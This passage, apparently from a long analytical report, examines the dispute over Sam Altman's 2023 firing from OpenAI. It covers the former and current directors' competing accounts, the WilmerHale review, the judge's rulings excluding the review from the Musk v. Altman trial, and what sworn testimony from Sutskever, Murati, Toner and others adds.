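They also wrote that in six months of "nearly daily contact" with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and always on good terms with his senior managers. They regretted that Toner kept returning to issues that the review had "thoroughly examined".

That last remark implies that WilmerHale had looked into the matters Toner was raising, including the alleged lying to the board. The published summary had not said so. If the firm did examine whether Altman lied, Taylor and Summers presumably knew its conclusion, and this was an obvious occasion to report it.

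The only example from the podcast they took up was ChatGPT. They wrote that OpenAI had released it as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This explains why nobody at the company thought the launch important, but they tacitly conceded that the board did not hear about it in advance. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, objects to a similar argument made in an anonymous post on X. He points out that the earlier model was a tool for programmers, while ChatGPT was a product for the public. He is right about the difference, though it looked much smaller in November 2022 than it did afterwards.

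The two sides partly agreed on regulation. Taylor and Summers supported "effective regulation of artificial general intelligence" and noted that Altman had "implored" lawmakers to regulate AI, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They also mentioned OpenAI's discussions with governments and Altman's seat on a US Department of Homeland Security advisory board.

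Toner and McCauley had worried about this kind of involvement. They wanted policymakers to "act independently of leading AI companies" and warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators, and of rules that protect established firms from competitors. Altman's advisory seat is poor evidence that OpenAI had accepted the former directors' point, though it is not capture, since officials need to hear from people who build the technology.

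Taylor and Summers also listed safety measures, including voluntary commitments to the White House and a new safety and security committee. OpenAI had announced the committee on 28 May, with board members leading it and Altman among its members. Both measures might have been useful, but they were further examples of a company governing itself, which Toner and McCauley had argued would fail under commercial pressure.

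The table compares the claims that the two women made that week with what Taylor and Summers wrote in *The Economist*.

| Claim | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Governments must regulate AI | They agreed | Answered |
| Companies cannot govern themselves under profit pressure | Voluntary commitments and a new board committee | Answered in part |
| Senior leaders described a "toxic culture of lying" and psychological abuse | Altman had been collegial with his managers for six months | Answered in part |
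| Altman misled the prior board over several years | A general denial; he had been forthcoming with the new board | Answered in part |
| The board learned of ChatGPT from Twitter | It was a research project built on an existing model | Answered in part |
| Altman did not disclose that he owned the Startup Fund | None | Not addressed |
| He gave inaccurate information about safety processes | None, beyond the finding on product safety | Not addressed |
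| He lied to directors to remove Toner | None | Not addressed |
| OpenAI gave few specifics and released no report | The number of documents and a description of the interviews | Not addressed |

Taylor and Summers did not have to respond to every point in a podcast, but they chose to answer the example that was easiest to excuse and passed over three that were harder to excuse.

### Safety or candor

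Marcus called the core of the reply "misdirection", though he said it might have been accidental. He argued that Taylor and Summers had refuted an accusation nobody had made, because the prior board had said that Altman was "not consistently candid" and had never claimed that an immediate safety problem forced it to act.

Marcus also pointed out that Taylor and Summers stopped quoting OpenAI's summary after its list of excluded concerns. They left out the next sentence, which gives the actual reason for the firing: "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust". According to Marcus, they never used the word "candor" and wrote about trust only in connection with software.

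The omission is hard to defend, because someone who read only *The Economist* would have learned what the firing was not about without learning that WilmerHale had broadly confirmed the reason the directors gave. Taylor and Summers also could not easily have misunderstood the accusation, since Toner had told *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that the firing was not about AI safety and that its goal was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune, 2023).

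Marcus overstates his case in one respect, because Toner and McCauley had raised safety themselves. They wrote that Altman had undermined oversight of internal safety protocols, and they cited the departure of safety researchers as a bad sign. A reader could reasonably have taken the article as a claim that OpenAI had become unsafe under Altman. Taylor and Summers, as current directors, had good reason to answer that claim, but they did not answer the article's main accusation.

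Taylor and Summers's answer had some effect on how the dispute was reported. A Reuters report carried by The Star said the former directors had alleged that "concerns over artificial intelligence safety" necessitated the firing. That is much closer to what Taylor and Summers denied than to what Toner and McCauley had written.

Marcus agrees that safety and candor are connected, and a later report gives an example. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow wrote in 2026 that Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of an upcoming model. By Farrow's account, Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

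Marcus also concludes that Altman's actions must have contributed to the loss of trust, because OpenAI would otherwise have said that the prior board imagined it. His conclusion is likely but not certain, since OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with its former directors.

### Six months with a new board

Other critics focused on the phrase "highly forthcoming". They said Altman's behavior towards a different board afterwards was weak evidence about whether he had misled the prior board, as Toner and McCauley alleged.

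Altman had good reason to be careful in those six months. He had just been fired over a lack of candor with directors, and lawyers were investigating him for the first half of the period. Even a habitually evasive person would probably have been more forthcoming than usual. It also takes time to find out that someone has misled you, because you usually have to learn the truth from another source first. Toner, who joined the board in 2021 and voted to fire Altman in 2023, might also have called him forthcoming after her first six months.

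The disagreement is over how likely Taylor and Summers were to catch Altman if he misled them. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a new board would call an honest chief executive forthcoming 95% of the time, and would say the same 80% of the time about one who had misled his previous directors. A reader who thought Altman was 50% likely to be honest should then raise that to about 54% after reading Taylor and Summers's praise. If a dishonest chief executive in nearly daily contact with his directors would slip up more often, so that the second figure was only 40%, the same reader should move to about 70%.

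Bret Taylor and Larry Summers's nearly daily contact with OpenAI lends some support to their description of Altman as "highly forthcoming", because most boards see far less of their companies. They also had access to the investigation's findings and knew what to watch for. But they did not mention checking anything Altman told them against another source, and one such example would have been stronger evidence than the description itself.

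The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements was a recent but inconclusive test of Altman's candor with the board. Altman wrote that month that he had not known about the clause on vested equity and should have. If that was true, he had nothing to tell the board, and it had no reason to change its view of his candor. But if he had known, he had misled the public, and Taylor and Summers would have needed to ask whether he had misled them too. They did not say in their reply whether they had looked into this. In a commentary on the podcast, Fortune (2024) treated Toner's allegations as one more reason to distrust Altman, alongside Johansson's complaint that OpenAI had imitated her voice and the company's failure to give its safety team the resources it had promised. These episodes may reflect on Altman's character, but none of them shows what he told the prior board.

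The six months are more relevant to whether Altman should have stayed on. Directors have to decide whether they can work with their chief executive, and good conduct since his return counts towards that even if he behaved badly before. Taylor and Summers could have said openly that they were making this judgement, but instead they used the six months to answer an accusation about his earlier conduct.

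### The case for the reply

Toner and McCauley had published very little proof. They quoted unnamed executives, and Toner said on the podcast that she couldn't share all her examples. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that directors compared notes on their conversations with Altman, but nobody had released the notes. Readers in May 2024 had to weigh the claims of two former directors against those of two current directors, who had at least commissioned an investigation and heard both sides.

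The accusers also had something to gain from being believed. They had lost their board seats and much of the public argument, and Hetzner noted that readers could attribute Toner's remarks to "sour grapes". But her explanation had stayed the same since December, and her claim about the campaign against her matched what journalists had already reported. The current directors Taylor and Summers also had reputations at stake, because they were defending a review they had supervised and a chief executive they had chosen to keep.

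Producing documents was also much harder for Toner and McCauley than for OpenAI. The emails, messages and records of safety approvals belonged to the company, and former directors generally have to keep such material confidential. Their failure to publish such documents is therefore only slight evidence that none existed. If Altman had told the board about the fund, or told it the truth about the safety processes, OpenAI could have said so and perhaps shown it.

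Taylor and Summers had a legal reason to be vague, since OpenAI might have lost its privilege if they had written that WilmerHale believed Altman about a particular conversation. That is a weaker excuse for not stating facts, which privilege does not cover. Taylor could have said, without mentioning WilmerHale, whether Altman had told the board about the Startup Fund.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, offered a more moderate defence. He thought the prior directors had meant well and did not deserve hatred, but that Altman's faults were not serious enough to justify firing him. He considered it a difficult judgement on which reasonable people could disagree. He also thought that directors who fire a chief executive owe everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation, and the prior board never gave one while it could still have changed the outcome. Toner offered hers six months after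 Altman's return.

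## Why a court kept the review from a jury

In *The Economist*, Taylor and Summers had used the review to answer two former directors. In early 2026, Elon Musk expected OpenAI's lawyers to use it against him at trial, so he asked Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge hearing his lawsuit, to keep it from the jury. She granted most of his request.

### What Musk was suing over

*Musk v. Altman* was about OpenAI's funding rather than the firing. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers described a dispute over Musk's "large, charitable donations" in OpenAI's early years and Microsoft's later investments in its for-profit ventures. Money given for a stated charitable purpose can create a charitable trust, which obliges the recipient to spend the money on that purpose. Musk argued that OpenAI had broken such a trust and that Altman and Brockman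 had enriched themselves in the process.

Musk's November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims. Shortly before jury selection, the judge let him drop all but two, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which removed his fraud claims from the case. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm and a court order removing Altman and Brockman from their posts. The prior board had tried to do roughly the same in November 2023, for different reasons.

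The trial, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ended in May 2026 when the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were two to three years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, The Decoder (2026) reported. They did not decide the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, or OpenAI's defense that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff. Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence on timing was strong enough that she was "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported.

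Nobody knew in February that the case would end that way. Both sides were preparing for a trial about what Altman and Musk had promised each other years earlier, often in private conversations. The judge said during the trial that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). That made the board's firing of Altman for a lack of candor useful to Musk, and OpenAI could have used a respected law firm's review to respond.

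### The documents behind the firing

In July 2025 Thomas Hixson, a magistrate judge who handled disputes over evidence before the trial, ordered OpenAI to give Musk's lawyers documents about Altman's firing. He agreed that the information was "relevant" to the charitable trust and fraud claims, according to *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025). He also granted Musk's request for material on alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman, MLex reported in *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025).

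Neither account mentions WilmerHale's files. A party ordered to produce documents on a subject can ordinarily withhold privileged ones, usually by listing them so that its opponent can challenge the claim of privilege. If the privilege was valid, it would have covered the firm's interview notes and its advice to Taylor and Summers, but not the directors' and executives' own papers and messages from 2023.

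One such document was a memo about Brockman held by Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who had voted for the firing. The public knew only that it was "self-deleting". In October 2025, Hixson ordered Sutskever to hand it over, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order two weeks later. She wrote that the board had reviewed the memo before firing Altman (MLex, 2025).

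The committee's summary had not mentioned the memo or any other specific piece of evidence, so the lawsuit was starting to supply some of what critics had wanted from a published report. But it supplied only the underlying evidence, at first only to the plaintiff, and did not reveal how WilmerHale had interpreted it.

### Musk's objections

On 24 February 2026, Musk's lawyers filed a motion in limine, a request before trial that the judge exclude or admit particular evidence. Such motions exist because jurors may not be able to forget something they have heard, even if the judge tells them to. The next day, the parties exchanged briefs about what the jury should see, and Altman's firing was among the subjects, according to *Musk, OpenAI Spar Over AG OKs, Altman Firing, AI Safety* (Koenig, 2026).

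Musk's lawyers argued first that the review would be unfairly prejudicial. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweigh its value as proof. Prejudice is unfair when it tempts jurors to decide for a bad reason, not merely when the evidence hurts one side. According to PYMNTS, Musk's lawyers argued that jurors might rely on the reputation of a prominent firm instead of judging the facts themselves.

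This was a fairly strong argument, given how little OpenAI had published. In March 2024, journalists had read "did not mandate removal" and reported that the investigation had cleared Altman. Jurors who heard the same words from a witness could easily have made the same mistake, and they would have had less chance to check the wording.

The second objection was that the evidence contained hearsay, which is a statement that someone made outside the courtroom and that a party offers as proof that it is true. Courts distrust hearsay because the opponent cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. WilmerHale's findings had several layers of it. An employee might have told the lawyers what Altman said in a meeting, the lawyers told Taylor and Summers what they concluded from their interviews, and the committee then put a version into a press release. A witness reading the release aloud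 could not have answered questions about the first two steps unless he had been present for them.

The review did not fit the exceptions well. Courts often admit the findings of official investigations, but WilmerHale is a private firm. Courts also admit records made in the ordinary course of business, but in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) the Supreme Court refused to extend that exception to a train engineer's statement about an accident, because the railroad had taken it mainly for use in litigation rather than for running trains. A detailed written report from WilmerHale would have had much the same problem. So the choice to keep the findings oral, whatever its other faults, is probably not why the jury never heard them.

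OpenAI had a way around the hearsay rule. A statement is not hearsay if a party offers it only to show its effect on the person who heard it. OpenAI could have offered the review only to show that its directors had listened to WilmerHale's lawyers and kept Altman in good faith, not to prove that the lawyers were right. But that would have exposed it to Musk's third objection, "selective privilege disclosures".

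### Proof for one side, secret from the other

Courts generally do not let a company use privilege as both a sword and a shield by relying on its lawyers' advice while keeping that advice secret. In *Chevron v. Pennzoil* (1992), Pennzoil argued that its tax position was reasonable because it was based on its lawyers' advice. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Pennzoil could not make that argument and also withhold the advice.

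If Taylor had told the jury that the board kept Altman because an outside firm had investigated him, Musk's lawyers would have asked which accusations the firm had looked into, which witnesses it had believed and what it had said about Altman's honesty. By answering, Taylor would have risked OpenAI's privilege over the whole subject, including the interview notes. If OpenAI's lawyers had objected to the questions, the jurors would have heard the favorable conclusion with no way to test it. PYMNTS reported that Musk complained of such a one-sided summary and of limits on his ability to examine the review's scope or independence.

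OpenAI had recently lost a similar argument in the copyright litigation against it, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025). The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of willful infringement, and the court held that OpenAI had put its own good faith at issue by disputing this, and had thereby waived privilege. The court considered it irrelevant that OpenAI had said it would not rely on any particular legal communication. The problem would have been clearer in Musk's case, because OpenAI would have been relying directly on its lawyers' work.

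### What the judge allowed

Gonzalez Rogers heard the parties on 13 March and granted Musk's motion in part in a written ruling on 25 March. She allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing. She considered this harmless because an organization's reliance on legal advice is "neither surprising nor controversial".

Defense witnesses could not testify that "a prominent law firm conducted an independent investigation upon which OpenAI relied". The word "prominent" would have encouraged jurors to defer to the firm's reputation. "Independent" would have stated as fact something Musk disputed, and "relied" would have raised the question of what the lawyers had advised.

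Gonzalez Rogers gave a more practical reason. She wrote that OpenAI could not "bolster its position or reliance" by referring to the scope or nature of the investigation, because this would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". Musk's side would probably have wanted to question Taylor about how he got his seat, show the jury Altman's messages to Microsoft proposing him, and ask who had attended the briefings. OpenAI might have needed to call Sahni or Levin, the WilmerHale lawyers, to defend their methods. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) gave Musk and OpenAI 24 hours each to present their cases, including opening and closing arguments. Spending some of those hours on the quality of WilmerHale's work in early 2024 would have done little to help jurors decide whether OpenAI had misused donations made years before.

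She also saw no basis for admitting five exhibits: the board resolutions, OpenAI's March 2024 announcement, two sets of emails documenting media coverage, and a social media post by Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer. The emails would have been especially poor evidence because news coverage of the review came largely from OpenAI's own announcement, and a juror could have mistaken it for outside confirmation.

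The headline of Atkins (2026), *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial*, slightly overstates the ruling. The judge let witnesses mention the lawyers and left two ways for the excluded evidence to come back. If one side "opened the door" by raising a subject in a way that made the excluded evidence necessary for a fair answer, the other could ask her to reconsider. Had Musk's lawyers told the jury that OpenAI never looked into the accusations against Altman, for example, OpenAI would have had a good case for mentioning WilmerHale. Either side could also use excluded material to impeach a witness (challenge the witness's credibility) after discussing it with the judge. If Taylor had testified that the review found Altman completely honest, Musk's lawyers could have asked to confront him with OpenAI's announcement, which contains no such finding.

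### Other outsiders' conclusions

The judge did not single out WilmerHale. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware finished examining OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and neither objected. OpenAI would obviously have wanted the jury to know this, but Musk asked the judge to exclude it.

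Gonzalez Rogers treated the decisions of the two attorneys general much as she had treated the review. OpenAI's witnesses could mention that the company had negotiated with the attorneys general, but not what the officials had decided. She called the press releases about the decisions hearsay, and noted that nobody from either office was due to testify. Admitting the evidence would have meant "a one-sided presentation", she wrote, with no chance of cross-examination. She again refused to hold a mini-trial. She kept these conclusions from the jury even though nobody had accused the attorneys general of owing their jobs to Altman, which makes it harder to read the WilmerHale ruling as a sign of distrust.

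OpenAI won some rulings on similar grounds. Musk wanted to use depositions, or sworn pretrial testimony, from the former directors Toner and McCauley. McCauley had discussed a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article about the firing in hers. Gonzalez Rogers excluded the passages that quoted or responded to the article, because no trial witness had written it and Musk could not bring it in through a "backdoor". She also excluded a former OpenAI executive's May 2024 posts explaining why he was leaving.

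The judge allowed Musk to use Toner and McCauley's testimony about their own article in *The Economist*. He did not plan to put the article itself into evidence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that "Toner and McCauley authored the Economist article," so lawyers could properly ask Toner about statements she had written. OpenAI's lawyers could ask her what she had seen for herself, what others had told her and why she had used particular words, which they could not have done with a press release.

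| Evidence | Allowed? | The judge's reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI consulted lawyers about the firing | Yes | Relying on lawyers is unsurprising |
| A prominent firm carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied | No | It would require a mini-trial |
| The resolutions, the March 2024 announcement, emails about coverage and Murati's post | No | No basis to admit them, given the ruling on the investigation |
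| The attorneys general's decisions on the restructuring | No | Hearsay in the press releases; nobody from their offices to cross-examine |
| Testimony quoting the *Wall Street Journal* article | No | Hearsay; no trial witness wrote it |
| Testimony about the *Economist* article | Yes | Toner and McCauley wrote it |

### How much the ruling proves

The judge's refusal to let witnesses call the investigation "independent" was not a finding that the review was biased, though a critic could present it as one. Gonzalez Rogers did not assess Taylor and Summers's ties to Altman, compare the summary with the evidence, or decide whether WilmerHale had reached the right conclusions. She also did not rule on whether OpenAI had waived privilege, which became unnecessary once she had stopped the company from relying on the review.

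Her ruling gives the critics a little support. She would not let OpenAI benefit from the words "independent investigation" without a contest over whether they were true, and she recognized that this could take a lot of time. Musk said the jurors would have a favorable conclusion, the name of a well-known firm and no way to question anybody, and readers of the March 2024 summary were in the same position. But courts exclude plenty of accurate information because testing it would take too long, and newspaper readers can give the summary whatever weight they think is right.

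OpenAI had some reason to consider the exclusion unfair. The jurors could hear former directors describe Altman as dishonest, but not that outside lawyers had reviewed the matter for three months before the board confirmed him in his job. Some jurors may have assumed that nobody had investigated. Still, OpenAI could question those directors and call its own witnesses, and both Taylor and Altman testified in person. Their sworn testimony, which Musk's lawyers could test by cross-examination, was better evidence about Altman's candor than the review's finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

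OpenAI won without the review, and the excluded evidence very probably would not have changed the result. The jurors decided when Musk should have known enough to sue, and nothing WilmerHale found about Altman's dealings with his directors would have helped them decide that. Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. If an appeals court ordered a new trial on the merits, OpenAI would again have to choose between keeping WilmerHale's work secret and using it as a defense.

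## What sworn testimony adds to the summary

The jurors in *Musk v. Altman* heard from many of the people whose accounts WilmerHale would have had to weigh, though they never heard the firm's conclusions. Sutskever and Altman testified in person in May 2026, and the court played recorded depositions of Murati, Toner and McCauley. Long extracts from Sutskever's October 2025 deposition are also public.

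These witnesses supplied details that the Special Committee had left out, and they faced questioning by opposing lawyers. But they testified roughly two years or more after the events, in a case about Musk's donations, and each side's lawyers chose topics that helped their clients.

### Sutskever's 52 pages

According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever sent D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley a 52-page memo about Altman. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever had already told the three directors this in person, and they, or D'Angelo alone, had asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought they should fire Altman. He didn't send Altman the memo because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He sent it to the directors by disappearing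 email because he feared it would leak.

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever how he knew what he had written. He named Murati as his source for most of the examples she raised.

| Claim in the memo | Sutskever's source | Whom he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior | Murati, relaying what OpenAI executive Brad Lightcap had told her | Lightcap |
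| Altman lied to Murati about the views of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI lawyer, on a safety review | Murati, with screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for giving him feedback | Murati's screenshots, at least in part | Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between them |
| The payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman told Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how he would run the company | His own experience | Not applicable |

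This line of questioning was damaging. Sutskever said he had "fully believed" Murati and that it had not occurred to him to speak to the people he named. The Y Combinator story reached the directors third-hand, and Paul Graham later disputed a version of it. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

He did not withdraw his accusations, though. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the safety-review episode, he said no. He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation", and in the memo he had suggested people for the directors to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether anyone had followed up on these suggestions. WilmerHale could have done so a few weeks later. OpenAI says the firm interviewed executives, but doesn't say which ones.

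The clearest first-hand accusation in the public extracts concerns the episode with Pachocki, and it is fairly mild. A chief executive who tells two researchers different things might be lying to one of them, but he might also have changed his mind or wanted to avoid an argument. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had perceived it as lying, Sutskever's lawyer objected, and Sutskever never answered.

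Sutskever had reasons to be biased both for OpenAI and against Altman. He still held a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so his accusations are harder to dismiss as an attempt to hurt it. But he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the trial he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Someone who has been building a case for that long may read ambiguous events in the worst light.

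He also confirmed sending the board a second memo, critical of Brockman. He does not describe its accusations in the public extracts, and his lawyers resisted questions about who had copies. The committee published nothing about Brockman's conduct.

### Murati as the first-hand witness

Because Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati, her testimony matters more than his on several points. She said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also said he had at times been deceptive with her and others.

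Her most specific example concerned OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviews models before release. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need the panel's review. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Kwon. This is apparently the episode in Sutskever's memo, where the model was GPT-4 Turbo.

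Murati heard Altman's statement herself but learned from others what the lawyers had decided, so Kwon would be the best witness on whether the statement was false. Even if it was false, Altman might have misunderstood Kwon. Still, Murati's testimony is much stronger evidence than Sutskever's version, because Altman was speaking to her and she checked his statement with Kwon, whom he was citing.

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes one main document by Murati, a list of complaints dated 30 September 2022 that she apparently shared with Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she didn't hear of them from others. The list predates the firing by more than a year, so she can't have invented these complaints to justify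 it. But the passages Field quotes are about poor management and contain no clear accusation of lying.

Murati's behavior after the firing complicates her testimony. She was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. She also exchanged 78 text messages with him over 14 hours that weekend, telling him she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" of the board and "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much she had influenced the directors in her conversations with them. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Field concluded that Murati's documents mostly make her story more confusing.

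She could have believed both that Altman had misled her and that firing him in this way would destroy the company. In her deposition she said that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Her support for his return is therefore weak evidence that she had changed her mind about his honesty.

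Murati also said the problems had continued after Altman came back, and that he put off decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. She was still chief technology officer in May 2024, when Taylor and Summers wrote that Altman had always been on good terms with his senior managers. They may have seen only polite exchanges between Altman and his managers, or Murati may not have told them about the problems.

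### Toner and McCauley on the boardroom

Toner and McCauley had seen less of Altman's daily work, but they knew firsthand what he had told the board. Toner said there had been "no one single cause" for the firing and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to oversight, Fortune reported.

She repeated several examples from her 2024 podcast interview, now under oath. She said she had not been surprised to learn of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, supported her account. According to Robertson and colleagues, Zilis testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised internally. Zilis was hardly neutral, since she has children with Musk and his lawyers also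 represented her. But Taylor and Summers had never claimed that the board knew about the launch in advance. Zilis's testimony mainly undermines their suggestion that the launch was too minor for anyone to mind.

The accusation about Toner's board seat concerns something Altman told Sutskever. Field and Lopatto (2026) summarize the testimony as saying that Altman told him another director had suggested Toner should resign, which that director denied. Only Sutskever and Altman could therefore say what Altman's words had been. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled discussing Toner's possible departure with Altman but said, "I don't remember the specifics." He also said he had supported her removal at some point, and that her paper had been "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. The most serious of Toner's claims thus depended on a conversation that she had not heard and that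 Sutskever, at least in that answer, could not reconstruct. Any notes he made in 2023 would be better evidence than his memory.

According to Futurism, McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behavior. She also testified that employees had copied his lying and that this had produced "a culture of deceit". She is the best witness to her own doubts, but her knowledge of how employees behaved must have come largely from others, since she did not work at OpenAI.

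OpenAI's lawyers challenged the directors more on how they had carried out the firing than on these incidents. Toner acknowledged that the board had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, pulled their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers.

She also faced questions about a possible merger with Anthropic, a rival company. Sutskever had testified that the directors discussed one with Anthropic's leaders on the weekend after the firing, that he was "very unhappy about it", and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". By Sutskever's account, the talks began after the firing and ended very quickly, so the proposal looks much more like an improvised response to the crisis than a motive for the firing. Had the directors fired Altman to hand OpenAI to a competitor, the reasons they gave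 in public would have been false.

### Altman's answer

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to KEYT, and said there had been "misunderstandings". He did not deny that directors had ended up with wrong information, and his statement leaves open the possibility that he misled them unintentionally.

Lopatto and Field (2026) report that Altman described his shock at the firing. He said the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain further. He warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and they said it was too late to stop. Two days later Murati texted him that the board had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Because the directors could explain their reasons to Murati, their refusal to explain them to Altman is harder to excuse.

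Altman said he had never received any money from the OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he had held the controlling position temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have faced tax problems. In 2024 the company had said that putting the fund in his name was the quickest way to start. Both explanations may be true, but they don't address Toner's complaint that he had not told the board about the arrangement.

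Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, attacked Altman's honesty. DW reported that when Molo asked Altman whether he had misled people in business, Altman first called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and, when pressed, said "I do not think so." Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused Altman under oath. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice. Molo also raised Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. That statement had left out an indirect interest.

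Much of this questioning was of limited use. For more than ten minutes Molo went through people who had called Altman a liar or a schemer, until the judge wanted him to move on. A long list of accusers is some evidence of Altman's reputation, but some of them may have been repeating each other, as Sutskever had repeated Murati. Altman would have found it harder to answer detailed questions about a single conversation, such as what he told Murati about Kwon and why.

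### Checking the findings against the testimony

The testimony strongly supports WilmerHale's main finding, that a breakdown in trust led to the firing. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all described one. But the committee called it a breakdown "between the prior Board and Mr. Altman", which suggested that it involved no one beyond the board's six members. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had accused Altman in writing of lying, relying largely on material from the chief technology officer. Both senior managers had lost some confidence in Altman before the outside directors acted.

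The same evidence explains the "internal management challenges" that the prior board had hoped to reduce. Both executives complained that Altman set colleagues against each other, and Murati had complained in writing a year earlier about constantly changing priorities. The committee could have described these problems in one sentence without naming either executive.

The testimony mostly supports the finding that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Murati said her criticisms were "completely management related". Toner spoke about honesty and oversight, and the first page of Sutskever's memo is about lying. None of them is known to have testified that the board fired Altman because a particular model was dangerous.

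Some of the evidence fits the summary less well. Murati's clearest example of a false statement by Altman was about whether a model needed a safety review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the firing. WilmerHale could still have treated such incidents as reasons for distrust rather than as safety concerns. Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, and Altman's statement could have been untrue even if it had.

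Taylor and Summers made a stronger claim in *The Economist* that is harder to defend. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" made it necessary to replace Altman. A chief executive who misstates whether a model needs a safety review creates some kind of safety concern, even if nobody is harmed. WilmerHale may have decided the episode was too minor to matter, but the committee never published such a judgment.

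The testimony supports WilmerHale's criticisms of the firing process more strongly than its other findings. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, said it was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. Toner confirmed that the directors had not heard Altman out. Nadella said the board struck him as "sort of amateur city" after he got no details about the reasons for the firing (Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever also confirmed the finding that the directors had not foreseen the upheaval, since he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

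He also gave a reason for the secrecy that the committee did not mention. He feared that Altman would use any warning to stop the discussions. If the directors never approached people such as McGrew, the same fear may explain why, since any of them could have tipped Altman off.

### What witnesses said about the review

Very little sworn testimony about the investigation itself has become public. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that the law firm had interviewed him, though he could not remember its name. Eddy asked whether he had any reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, and he answered, "Nothing to my knowledge." When she asked about the investigation's integrity, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge.

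His first answer helps the committee a little, because he had voted to fire Altman, but it is unclear how much he knew about Altman's part in choosing the two men. His second answer helps neither side.

He did not say in the public extracts what the investigators had asked him, whether he gave them his two memos or whether they questioned him about his sources. No sworn account of the investigators' interviews with Murati, Toner, McCauley or Altman seems to have surfaced either. The judge's ruling on the investigation probably explains much of this gap in the trial testimony.

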